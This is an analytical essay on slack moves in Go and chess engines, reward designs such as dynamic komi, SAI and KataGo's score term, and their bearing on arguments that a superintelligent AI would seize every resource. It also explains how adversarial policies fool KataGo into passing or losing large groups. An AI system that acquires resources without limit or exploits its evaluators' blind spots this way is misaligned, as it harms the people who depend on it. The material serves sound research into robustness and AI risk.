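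A researcher can test for indifference by making the lost points decisive. If the engine gives up two points when it leads by 2.5, the researcher removes two points from its territory in a settled part of the board and offers the same choice again. The slack move now loses, while the other move still wins by half a point. An engine that was indifferent should now take the points. Changing the board is better than changing the komi, because AlphaGo's network trained with only one komi.

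Redmond's games come close to a natural version of this test. The viewer reports that the careless moves reduced the margin but never lost the game, as we would expect if AlphaGo began to defend its points once they mattered. But this pattern partly results from how the games are described. If a leading side gave away one point too many, it would lose, and a reviewer might describe the game as a comeback by the other side. Counting all games in which one side led late, including those it went on to lose, would avoid this problem.

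### Points paid for safety

A slack move can also raise the chance of winning if it makes the rest of the game more predictable. Suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the current lead, with a spread, or standard deviation, that measures how much could still change. The chance of winning is then

win probability = Φ(lead/spread)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number.

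White leads by 8 points with a spread of 6, so it wins 90.9% of the time. Adding a stone to a group that might come under attack lowers its lead to 5 points but reduces the spread to 3, so White wins 95.2% of the time. The move nearly halves the risk of losing. With the spread at 3, it would improve White's chances as long as it gave up less than 4 points.

The mathematics magazine Chalkdust illustrates the same principle with a coin game. A player has ten turns and may flip up to ten fair coins on each, gaining a point for every head and losing one for every tail. The opponent always finishes with 5 points. The player's average score is zero under any strategy, so a player maximizing average score has no reason to prefer one to another. But their chances of winning differ. Flipping all 100 coins wins with a probability of 0.31. The best strategy is to gamble heavily while behind and stop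 as soon as the score reaches 6, which wins with a probability of 0.51.

Kierulf's reading of move 80 in game 1 is an explanation of this type, and human players do the same. Spight mentions the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp's strategy of answering every move that creates a large new threat. This lets the opponent dictate much of the play but limits how much they can gain, so it is worth considering with a big enough lead.

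In Redmond's endgames, by contrast, the viewer noted that the inferior moves didn't reduce the uncertainty, and safety would be an unlikely explanation under the normal model. Giving up 2 points of a 2.5-point lead divides the lead by five, so it raises the chance of winning only if it also cuts the spread to less than a fifth. With 20 moves left and most of the board settled, there is seldom enough uncertainty for a single move to remove that much.

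To test whether a slack move made a win safer, a researcher can have a strong engine play many games from the position after that move and many from the position after the move that keeps the points. If the slack move was safer, the player should win more often after it, and the final margins should vary less. With about 270 games from each position, the difference between win rates of 90.9% and 95.2% would be twice its standard error. The tiny difference at a lead of 20 in the earlier formula would take about 300,000 games from each position to reach the same ratio.

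The choice of engine for those games matters. A programmer who posts as lightvector and later wrote KataGo compared AlphaGo's win estimates to the chance of winning if two erratic amateurs finished the game at high speed. A defensive stone may raise that chance by preventing blunders that strong players would never make. AlphaGo could give up points for a move that is safer by its own estimates but adds no safety in the actual game.

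### Plain error

Engines also give away points that they turn out to need. According to lightvector, the Go program Zen lost games this way. It would overrate its position in one part of the board, evaluate the game as comfortably won and give up points elsewhere. When the overrating became apparent, the remaining lead was too small to make up for it.

Zen still played slack moves when it had reached the level of top professionals. A British player who posts as Uberdude cites its game against Park Junghwan in the World Go Championship. A professional commentator judged Zen to be ahead by about the value of komi. Zen then lost some of this lead, probably by giving up points it calculated it didn't need, and lost more when it misjudged some dead stones. It also had difficulties with the komi and the scoring rules.

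The participants disagreed about what to fix. According to lightvector, giving up points never loses a game on its own, because an engine that evaluated the position correctly would have kept any points it needed. Correcting the evaluation would prevent the loss just as well and improve the engine's play in general. Robert Jasiek had argued earlier that AlphaGo's simulated reading has holes, so it should play the endgame perfectly whenever it can, to be in a better position when it does make a mistake.

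Both arguments are sound. Suppose an engine leads by 6.5 points and gives up 3, and there is a 1% chance that a group it considers safe is in fact dead, which would lose it another 5. If the group is dead, the engine now loses a game it would have won with its original lead. The slack move has therefore lowered its true chance of winning by about one percentage point, though its estimate hasn't changed. Better judgement would remove the problem, as lightvector argues, but until the engine has it, extra points give some protection against such mistakes.

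The example also shows that a move can be both indifferent and mistaken, because the engine is indifferent by its own estimates and those can be wrong. A researcher can test for error by repeating the decision with far more search or by consulting a stronger engine. If the slack move then turns out to have a lower chance of winning than the alternatives, it was an error. The test with decisive points also helps, because an engine that still gives those points away when they decide the game has misevaluated the position.

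The evidence from Hex and Redmond's endgames favours indifference as the explanation for slack moves, and Zen's defeats show that error is common enough to take seriously. Safety is still a plausible explanation for individual moves such as move 80, but nobody in these accounts checked those moves by playing out the alternatives.

### Desperate moves when losing

An engine that maximizes its probability of winning may waste points when it is far behind as well as when it is far ahead, because in both cases a few points barely change that probability. For example, losing by 20 points is practically the same to the engine as losing by 22.

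AlphaGo did this in its fourth game against Lee. Lee's move 78 was widely praised as brilliant, but *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond became convinced on review that it didn't work. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point and that the estimate fell sharply at move 87.

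Several of AlphaGo's moves after its mistake made no sense to observers. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily answer. Such a threat loses points, or at least uses up a possibility that might have been valuable later.

The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, explained this as a consequence of maximizing the chance of winning. When every ordinary move probably loses, the program turns to moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct reply. This can be sensible, as the safety example shows when the players are exchanged. In the normal model, a player who is 5 points behind with a spread of 3 wins 4.8% of the time. Giving up another 3 points to raise the spread to 6 increases this to 9.1%.

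But a gamble needs some chance of success, and Lee was not going to miss an obvious reply. Kierulf offers a more convincing explanation for the worst moves. AlphaGo's search averages the results of the lines it tries, including lines in which the opponent ignores the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat leaves AlphaGo with a 1% chance of winning if Lee answers and 90% if he doesn't, while a quiet move keeps a 3% chance. If the search spends 95% of its effort on the correct answer and 5% on other replies, the threat's average is

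0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90% = 5.45%

so the search prefers it to the quiet move, although against a competent opponent it is worth only 1%. If only 1% of the effort went to the other replies, the average would fall to about 1.9% and the quiet move would be preferred. When AlphaGo is ahead, good moves have averages far above anything a hopeless threat can reach, so the distortion rarely matters.

Zen seems to have behaved similarly in a game against the professional Cho Chikun, described in course material from the University of Alberta. At move 137, Zen estimated its chance of winning at 64%, largely because its evaluation assumed the survival of a big group that Cho could kill. Its moves 156 and 158 gained little, and Cho guessed from them that the program was in trouble. After move 164 its estimate was down to 48%, and its operator resigned at move 168.

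Kierulf describes a remedy that his program SmartGo uses. When SmartGo is behind, it calculates as if the komi were more favourable, adjusting it until it would have a good chance of winning. It then plays sensible moves that would lose by a few points, and it can still win if the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf doubted that this would work well for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned to predict who would win but not by how many points.

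## Changing the reward so that the margin counts

SmartGo's remedy of changing the komi in its own calculations is a form of *dynamic komi*, a technique Petr Baudiš studied in *Balancing MCTS by Dynamically Adjusting the Komi Value* (2011). Programmers have since found several other ways to make the margin count in a Go engine's play without changing the game itself. Comparing these engines with ones that play only to win shows which points an engine takes in order to win and which it takes only if someone adds a preference for them.

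### Moving the winning line

The Go programs of Baudiš's time estimated their chances by playing out many partly random games from a position. With dynamic komi, a program tracks the share of these simulated games that it wins. When the share leaves a range such as 40% to 60%, the program changes the komi in its simulations to bring the share back into that range. A program that leads by 20 points then calculates as if it had to win by about 20.

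Raising the lead needed to win restores the differences between moves. In the invented formula used earlier to explain slack moves, two more points barely change the probability of winning at a lead of 20. If the lead needed to win rises by 20 points, the same two points raise the simulated probability from 50% to 73.1%.

The reward still depends only on whether the program wins, but a win now requires a bigger margin than the rules do, and the program can lose games by trying for that margin. Suppose a safe move is certain to win by 18 points, while a risky one wins by 22 points 55% of the time and otherwise loses. If the threshold for a win is 20 points, the safe move counts as a certain loss, so the program chooses the risky one.

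Other programs of the period kept the threshold between winning and losing and used the margin as a tie-breaker. They based 90% of a simulated game's value on who won and 10% on a curve that rises with the margin and flattens at both ends. Such a program plays the safe move in the example.

### Learning the margin from wins and losses

AlphaGo's value network had trained with only one komi, so it couldn't simply adopt dynamic komi. SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence) removes this limitation by modifying Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo Zero's method. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues first tried it on a small 7-by-7 board.

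For each position, SAI's network estimates two numbers, *α* and *β*, which together give a win probability for any number of bonus points *x*:

win probability = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*α* + *x*)))

Here *α* is the expected lead on the board of the player to move, and *x* includes the komi, which is negative for Black. *β* sets how steeply the probability rises with each point and is high when the score is nearly settled. The invented formula for slack moves is the same curve with *β* = 1/2.

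Training adjusts *α* and *β* to bring SAI's win probability at the komi of that game closer to the actual result, and never rewards a bigger win. Many pairs of *α* and *β* give the same probability, so one result can't determine both. SAI therefore restarts some games from a mid-game position, with a new komi that would make the position even by its own estimate. If Black seems to be 20 points ahead on the board, the new game has a komi of about 20, and its result helps to test the estimate. On the 7-by-7 board, the estimates for positions near the end of a game were typically within half a point of the true margin.

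SAI, which is trained on game outcomes, can therefore estimate its margin but is not rewarded for increasing it. This makes it possible to add a preference for larger margins separately.

### One network with different preferences

In a later paper on 9-by-9 Go, Morandin and colleagues added the preference to the step where the program chooses a move. Two settings between 0 and 1, *λ* and *μ*, control it, with *μ* no larger than *λ*.

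1. The program estimates its win probability *p* in the current position.
2. It calculates how many bonus points would change *p* to *λ* × 0.5 + (1 − *λ*) × *p*. For a player who is ahead, this number is negative, so it works as a handicap. The program does the same with *μ*.
3. During the search, it values each position by the average win probability over all the handicaps between these two.

The program maximizes its chance of winning when both settings are 0, and always plays as if the game were level, competing for every point, when both are 1. Setting *λ* to 1 and *μ* to 0 averages the win probability over every score from the real one to a level one. In the invented formula, extending a lead from 10 points to 12 raises this average from 86.3% to 93.8% but barely changes the plain win probability.

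The program fixes the range of handicaps at the position where the search starts. If it recalculated the range in later positions, a line containing a blunder would earn bonus points that partly hid the mistake.

Three strong SAI networks played 400 games with each setting against copies of themselves and against a weaker network, which was still better than a strong amateur. The table gives their average results as White when the preference for points applied only while the program's estimated chance of winning was above 50%. The margins cover only the games they won.

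| *λ* | *μ* | Wins against a copy | Winning margin | Wins against the weaker network | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Against the weaker network, the mildest preference for points raised the average margin from 7.5 to 17.7 without a measurable loss of wins. Both rows use the same networks, so the preference alone caused the change. When playing only to win, the engine missed an average of about ten points that it could have gained at little or no risk. This controlled comparison is better evidence of indifference to the margin than the comments on AlphaGo's games.

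Stronger preferences did reduce the number of wins. At the last setting, White won by 36.2 points on average but lost 9.3% of its games instead of 2.8%. Against an equal opponent, even the mildest preference lowered White's win rate by five percentage points, although it did not measurably lower Black's. The margins against an equal opponent are also harder to interpret, because a gamble that turns some narrow wins into losses and others into big wins raises the average margin in the games won.

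The networks had learned almost entirely by playing to win. In an extended version of the paper, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) explain that they mostly kept *λ* at 0 or 0.1 during self-play because high values clearly harmed performance. They also set both values to 0 for matches against two strong human players, because their priority was to win. SAI won its first game against one of them, Oh Chimin, by 2.5 points, and its own evaluations suggest it played suboptimal moves from move 20 on.

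### Imaginary points for a losing player

The same settings weaken play more when the program is behind. With both at 1 and no restriction to winning positions, the strong networks won only 0.5% of their games as Black against copies of themselves, down from 30%. Black starts slightly behind on this board, because the games used a komi of 7.5 points and SAI estimates that a fair komi would be 7. If the program evaluates positions with enough bonus points added to make the game level, it has no incentive to catch up.

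Against a weaker opponent, the same pretence can win games. The strong networks played White against the weaker one, which started with two handicap stones, partly offset by a more favourable komi. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games with *λ* at 0, but 12.0% and 22.5% with *λ* at 0.5. The third network didn't improve noticeably, and raising *λ* to 1 brought no further gain. The results for the first two fit Kierulf's reason for adjusting the komi when SmartGo is behind.

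### Suboptimal moves compared with Leela Zero

Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with a strong 9-by-9 version of Leela Zero, which plays only to win. Each program played 200 games as White against the weaker network, SAI with *λ* at 1 and *μ* at 0. Leela Zero won all of its games and SAI won 194. The researchers randomly picked 20 wins by each program, removed the names and asked two strong amateurs to score the games and look for suboptimal moves by the winner.

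| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Games without a suboptimal move | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Leela Zero was nevertheless the stronger player, winning 359 of 400 games against the same SAI network, so weaker play does not explain why it gave up more points.

The count covers games that contained a suboptimal move, so it doesn't show how many such moves there were or how much each one lost. The judges were also weaker than the programs and may have mistaken some good moves for bad ones. Their score estimates were more dependable, differing by 0.8 points on average in the 32 games that both judges rated as reliable. Leela Zero and SAI had different networks as well as different preferences, so the experiment with SAI's own settings better isolates the effect of the preference.

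### Rewarding nothing but the score

The simplest way to make the margin count is to replace the result with the final score. Morandin and colleagues argued in their first paper that this would weaken play, because an engine that averages scores may prefer a small chance of a huge win to a high chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move is certain to win by 0.5 points. Another has a 10% chance of winning by 60.5 and otherwise loses by 1.5. The second has the higher average score:

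0.1 × 60.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 4.7

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9-by-9 board to predict the final score and use that prediction to choose moves. They still selected networks by wins, replacing the old network only if the new one won at least 55% of 400 games against it.

The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. After a similar number of self-play games, its Elo rating was about 1,500 points below SAI's. From that gap, the Elo formula predicts that it would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI.

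The program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, though it was clearly ahead in several. It seemed unable to sacrifice a few stones for a better final result. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result.

The overreaching is what we would expect from a score maximizer. The reluctance to sacrifice is more surprising, because a score maximizer should also make sacrifices that improve the final result. This reluctance probably reflects weak play more than the objective. The experiment changed both what the network had to learn and how the program chose its moves, so we can't attribute the whole loss of 1,500 points to a preference for bigger wins. Scores may also be harder to learn from. SAI's milder settings weakened play far less, partly because its networks had already learned to win.

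### KataGo's limited reward for points

KataGo keeps winning as the main objective and adds a smaller reward for points. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the total value of a game that ends with margin *x* as

sign(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *b* is the width of the board and *x*₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of the search. For KataGo's main training run, Wu set the weight *c* to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

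The arctangent makes the score term flatten out. The table shows how much win probability is worth the same as finishing a given number of points above expectation, assuming a full-sized board, *c* at 0.4 and a certain margin.

| Points above expectation | Equivalent gain in win probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 19 | 10 |
| 50 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 17.6 |
| No limit | 20 |

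Wu explains that this shape rewards simple and likely gains without giving too much weight to large but unlikely ones. In the earlier gamble on a win by 60.5 points, with *x*₀ at zero, KataGo's formula gives the certain narrow win a value of about 1.01 and the gamble −0.79, whereas an engine that averaged raw scores would choose the gamble.

The term does more than break ties, because a nearly certain gain of ten points can outweigh a small drop in the chance of winning. KataGo therefore maximizes neither the chance of winning alone nor the score alone. The limit on the term also doesn't set a margin beyond which extra points stop counting, because at the start of each search the program moves *x*₀ to the current expected margin. If KataGo has just gone from 20 points ahead to 30, the steep part of the curve moves to 30, and the next few points are worth as much as the last few were.

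Wu added the term for practical reasons. An engine that plays only to win may give up territory it could easily keep, which makes its games less reliable examples for a network that is also learning to predict who will own each point. Moves that gain points in a one-sided game would usually be good in a closer game too, so rewarding them can help an engine learn to win.

Jane Street's *accelerating self play learning in go*, a blog post from the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that the score term sped up learning as far as the team had tested it and let KataGo play reasonably in handicap games. KataGo's announcement presented this benefit as contrary to experience with earlier Monte Carlo programs. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a reply on a computer Go mailing list, the programmer Brian Sheppard (2019) said that this left out important nuances, and that much of Wu's paper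 shows older techniques working in neural-network programs as well. Wu warned that some of his techniques might have to change or be phased out late in a longer training run. A benefit during learning therefore doesn't establish that a finished engine wins more often when it takes points into account.

### Ranking outcomes and finishing sooner

The designer of an engine like KataGo has to decide how much winning probability a point is worth. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) avoids this choice by using only a ranking of possible outcomes, such as quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones. After each game, the program calculates *f*, the fraction of recent self-play games that ended worse for the player on the same side. The reward is 2*f* − 1, which ranges from −1 to +1.

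A ranking still sets how much the margin counts relative to winning, based on the distribution of recent results. Suppose 40 of the last 100 games were losses. The best loss beats 39 games, the worst win beats 40, and a very good win might beat 90. Turning the best loss into the worst win then raises *f* by only 0.01, while turning the worst win into the very good one raises it by 0.50. An engine could therefore be rewarded more for improving a win than for winning at all. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus that creates a jump in reward between losses and wins, but the designer has to choose its size.

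The researchers tested the method on a small game in which each player has only a chess king, on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by reaching the other end or capturing the opponent's king, and a game with no winner after 180 single moves is a draw. After every round of training, the program played 18 games against a perfect player, and the scoring took into account how quickly it won or lost.

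The program rewarded only for the result took a long time to stop making delaying moves, which let games against the perfect player run out of time. Even at the end of training, it didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions. The program with the ranking started more slowly, because it had no past games to compare with, but then quickly learned to play well. The program with a hand-written reward for speed also learned quickly. The program with both the ranking and the bonus for winning learned faster early on, but got stuck for a while at a suboptimal level.

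In this game, a program that was indifferent to speed could fail to win. Each delaying move left it in a position that it could still win, but enough of them in a row led to a draw. Schmidt and colleagues say that slack moves occasionally lose an advantage in practice too. Their experiment shows how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in chess or Go.

Like the Hex program, chess engines can take longer to win than necessary. In 2020 Schmidt and colleagues still listed Leela Chess Zero among the programs that ignored secondary aims such as winning quickly. Its developers later added an output that predicts how many moves are left, to end aimless play in won positions. The search can use this prediction to choose the quicker of two moves that seem equally sure to win.

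## Judging whether a maximizer of success keeps adding to its lead

Experiments with Go programs suggest that an engine rewarded only for winning passes up points when it is far ahead. Yudkowsky (2024) used chess to argue nearly the opposite in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a reply to people who expect superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources. He calculates that an AI collecting all of the Sun's output would lose only about one part in 2.2 billion by letting Earth keep its sunlight. He argues that the AI would still take that sunlight unless it cared about something on Earth.

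This argument assumes that at least one such AI would want all the sunlight instead of taking a small share and stopping. He uses Stockfish as one example to support that assumption.

### The dispute over Stockfish's pawns

Yudkowsky writes that anyone who plays Stockfish 16 will find its pawns hard to take, except those it gives up to set a trap. He thinks it defends them as part of its general search for winning positions. He can imagine a version that lets the opponent have a pawn or two once its win is assured, but says "it's not simpler to build".

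In the comments on the post, NunoSempere replied that taking pawns from Stockfish is easy for a player who wants nothing else, and linked to games in which Stockfish lost five and six pawns. Zack Davis answered that the claim was about relative material. The second game ended with three pawns for NunoSempere and two for Stockfish, which chess players wouldn't normally describe as Stockfish giving up six pawns. gwern added that players who chase pawns reduce their own chances of winning, so Stockfish loses nothing by letting them.

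These games don't show slack, because a lost pawn counts as slack only if Stockfish could have kept it without weakening its position. They do suggest that an opponent playing to collect pawns for their own sake can get them from an engine playing to win by giving up winning chances in exchange. This exchange is no longer possible once the engine is certain to win, because the opponent has no winning chances left to give up. A better test of Yudkowsky's claim would use positions in which one winning move saves a pawn and another winning move loses it, and count how often Stockfish saves the pawn.

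Engines don't need every pawn to beat people. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an online essay, mentions that the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 from two pawns down. Stockfish would still try to keep those pawns, because its search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies.

### Whether an easygoing engine is harder to build

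A user called TsviBT suggested a way to make Stockfish give away material. If its evaluation is above +20 and would stay above +15 after losing a pawn, the program gives up the pawn for nothing. TsviBT expects this version to remain unbeatable, but agrees with Yudkowsky that it is more complicated than the original. Writing it also takes some knowledge of how Stockfish works.

The rule is only as reliable as Stockfish's evaluation. The essay on Stockfish describes a drawn position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything, yet Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until someone plays out the moves. The high thresholds give some protection against such mistakes. For example, when Stockfish misjudged Leela's fortress in the tournament game, its evaluation was +7, too low to trigger the rule.

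Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that an easygoing engine is sometimes simpler to build, citing HexHex, a Hex program that learns in roughly the same way as AlphaGo. Its developers struggled to make it finish won games quickly. Penalizing slow wins either had no effect or made it play worse. Maxwell Peterson, the viewer who described Michael Redmond's reviews of AlphaGo, added AlphaGo's shrinking leads as a second example. Developers have to do extra work to make these programs tenacious, as Wu did when he rewarded KataGo for points.

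The two sides were discussing different kinds of engine. Stockfish's networks learned from scores produced by its older evaluation or by Leela, rather than from game outcomes. Stockfish also rates positions on a scale that keeps rising after the game is effectively won, so it prefers +9 to +8 even though both should win easily. On a win-probability scale like AlphaGo's, the same two positions might be 99.8% and 99.9%, a difference that estimation errors can hide. In this respect Stockfish is closer to a score maximizer than to a success-probability maximizer.

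Stockfish fights for pawns because it can't search most positions to the end and has to rely on an evaluation that rewards material. Yudkowsky attributes the fight to Stockfish's search through possible outcomes, but a search that computed the true result of every position would rate all winning moves equally, however many pawns they lost.

His argument doesn't depend only on chess, however. He also says that if a company's AI went off to live quietly on a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Go programming offers some support for this, since Wu selected against slack partly to give KataGo better training games.

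The commenter who brought up HexHex expects selection to have limits, because developers could train an agent to give up when people would want it to without harming its performance much elsewhere. The commenter also doubts that an agent that pursues its objective regardless of the downsides would be much more effective than one that accepts only reasonable downsides.

### When one more unit is worth taking

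Costs can be included in a simple decision rule. An agent that cares about success and about the cost of achieving it should take one more unit of a resource as long as

Δ*p* × *V* > *c*

Here Δ*p* is the increase in the probability of success, *V* is how much better success is than failure, and *c* is how much the agent gives up to gain the unit, measured on the same scale as *V*. In Go, a player who takes a point mainly gives up the turn, which they could have used for something else. If both sides of the inequality are zero, the agent is indifferent.

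If an agent is already certain to succeed, another unit cannot raise its probability of success, so Δ*p* is zero. If the unit costs 1, the agent leaves it alone, whether success is worth 1,000 or a million. If the unit is free, the rule gives no reason to take it or to leave it. A Go engine has this certainty when it has searched every remaining line of a won endgame.

Now suppose the agent starts with a 10% chance of failure and each extra unit of margin halves that chance. The first unit is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, the second 25 and the sixth about 1.6. The seventh is worth only 0.8, less than the agent gives up to gain it, so the agent stops at six units, with a 0.16% chance of failure.

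If the value of success rises, the number of units the maximizer takes depends heavily on how fast the chance of failure shrinks with each unit. In the last column of the table, the chance of failure after *n* units is 10% divided by *n* + 1, which falls much more slowly than if each unit halved it.

| Value of success | Cost of a unit | Units taken if each halves the risk | Units taken if the risk falls slowly |
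|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 16 | 315 |
| Any | 0 | No limit | No limit |

Making each resource a thousand times easier to acquire has the same effect on how many an engine acquires as making success a thousand times more valuable. An engine that maximizes its probability of success can therefore accumulate many resources even if its objective gives no value to a larger lead, provided that resources are easy to acquire and each one slightly raises that probability.

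**Risks that a larger lead doesn't remove.** Suppose White leads a Go game by 10.5 points, but there is a 2% chance that one of its groups is dead, in which case it would lose 60 points. Two more points don't help, because White would still lose the game if the group were dead. If a win is worth 1,000, a defensive move that gives up four points and makes the group safe is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the agent reduces its lead. If White would lose only 12 points with the group, two extra points would be enough to win anyway, and it would make sense to take them.

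### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom describes an agent that must make 32 paperclips and keeps checking its count as long as checking doesn't use up anything it cares about. In a version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the agent must make exactly one million. Extra paperclips would spoil the result, but the agent could recount them, inspect each one for defects, and build more and more computing hardware to look for ways it might have failed.

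Under the decision rule, much depends on that last condition. Suppose the first count has a 1% chance of being wrong and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If a recount uses resources worth one millionth of the value of success, the agent stops after four. It might still be unsure about something that recounting can't settle, such as whether it has understood what counts as a paperclip. Bostrom's agent can then switch to another resource, such as computing hardware, which might help with doubts of that kind. It stops altogether only if every available way of reducing doubt uses resources worth more than the reduction.

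A game engine has far fewer options. After checkmate in chess or the final count in Go, the result is fixed and the engine has no moves left, so it can't recount the stones or buy hardware to check whether it won.

AlphaGo's slack moves are therefore not a counterexample to Bostrom's argument. His agent keeps taking precautions because it is never certain of success and can always do something more to reduce the doubt. A Go engine can become certain that it will win, and it can do nothing more once the game ends. Bostrom's agent also detects any improvement in its chances, however small, whereas the errors in a neural network's estimates hide the smallest improvements. An engine with imprecise estimates may so stop taking precautions while it still needs them.

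Go tests this directly, because the players themselves end the game by passing.

### An engine that stopped too early

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs they called adversaries to find weaknesses in KataGo.

1. An adversary started with a randomly set network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's wouldn't help to exploit it.
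2. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, where ordinary self-play would assume an opponent like itself.
3. It faced stronger and stronger versions of KataGo, moving on to the next when it won more than half of its games.

Training the first successful adversary took about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat this adversary, but it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time playing without search. Without search, that network is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

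The adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass. It secures one corner and leaves weak stones scattered across the areas that KataGo controls. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area counts only if it borders stones of a single colour. The adversary's corner counts, but the areas around its scattered stones don't count for KataGo because they border both colours.

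In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Critics questioned whether these losses should count. Two human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so KataGo would win. Some suggested that KataGo passed because its designers had made it play in a human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they switched off the features meant for human play, and that KataGo lost under rules it was trained and configured to use.

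Their reply is convincing about who won, but it doesn't fully explain the pass. KataGo trained under a mixture of rules, and its author estimated that these particular rules made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting nearly identical rules. The network receives the rules as an input, but a habit learned under other rules could still have carried over. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged the positions because they were so different from those in its self-play.

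The commenter who cited HexHex also cited this attack, and explained the pass as indifference, meaning that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was about the same whether or not it played on. KataGo's estimates fit that explanation, but without search it plays the move its network proposes and doesn't compare the chances after different moves. The network learned its proposals from earlier searches, in which passing in a settled, winning position usually did no harm. Indifference during training may therefore have produced a habit of passing that made KataGo lose here.

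The pass was an avoidable error rather than a slack move, because it lost the game. Under area scoring, a stone placed in a player's own secure area is worth as much as the empty point it fills, so KataGo could have captured the scattered stones while giving up almost no points. An agent like Bostrom's would have done so if it had any doubt about the result. KataGo's extra reward for points didn't help, because its network already scored those areas as KataGo's.

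A little search prevented the mistake. When KataGo examined 16 positions before each move, the strongest form of the attack that Wang and colleagues tested won only 8% of games, and at 32 positions the attack no longer worked.

### Whether training against such opponents removes slack

Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was safe even if it passed for the rest of the game. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play. When neither version used search, the restricted one won 45.6% of its games against the unrestricted one.

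Letting an engine stop too soon can lose it the game, but the rule forcing KataGo to continue also turned some wins into losses. In one position, KataGo was ahead and only a *seki* remained, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. The unrestricted version passed and won by 8.5 points, while the restricted version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5 points.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the restricted version, and it found a different weakness: it led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captured it. The adversary won 95.7% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture.

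In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The existing adversary gradually stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against one of the improved networks, which again examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a later version of the attack that won 56% of games against a still newer network examining 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary in the paper gets KataGo to play a stone that gives away two stones.

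Training against adversaries can correct an engine's estimates in positions it wrongly evaluates as won. Once those estimates reflect the danger, gaining points or defending will raise its estimated chance of winning, so it should start doing so and stop losing games through carelessness.

Adversarial training should leave harmless slack in place. A slack move gives up extra points but keeps the win, so an opponent can't punish it, and an engine rewarded only for the result gets +1 whether or not it takes the points. An adversary could change this only by lowering the engine's estimates of its winning chances in general. If the engine often lost from strange positions that had looked safe, it might lower its estimates for all unfamiliar positions and start to collect points as insurance. The KataGo results make this seem unlikely with the amount of training tried so far, because each correction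 worked against known attacks but left the engine open to new ones.

Researchers could measure the effect by comparing a network before and after training against adversaries. They would count the points each version gives away in positions that a much deeper search confirms as won. KataGo's reward for points would have to be off for both versions, since it also discourages giving points away. I expect the trained version to give away fewer points in positions that resemble the attacks, with little change elsewhere.

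### Indifference and restraint

Slack in a winning engine's play reflects indifference to extra points rather than restraint. A restrained player prefers to leave points for its opponent and would accept a slightly lower chance of winning to do so. An indifferent engine has no such preference, so its choice may depend on which move its network happens to propose. If ten areas are still open and the engine decides on each as if by tossing a coin, it leaves all ten to its opponent in only one game out of 1,024.

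An engine may therefore win by a larger margin even if it gains nothing from doing so. Wang and colleagues report that the passing adversary's average margin of victory kept rising after it was already winning almost every game, although they weren't training it to win by more. This example is ambiguous because they adapted KataGo's training method, and some of its preference for points may have carried over. Larger margins may also have come with more reliable wins.

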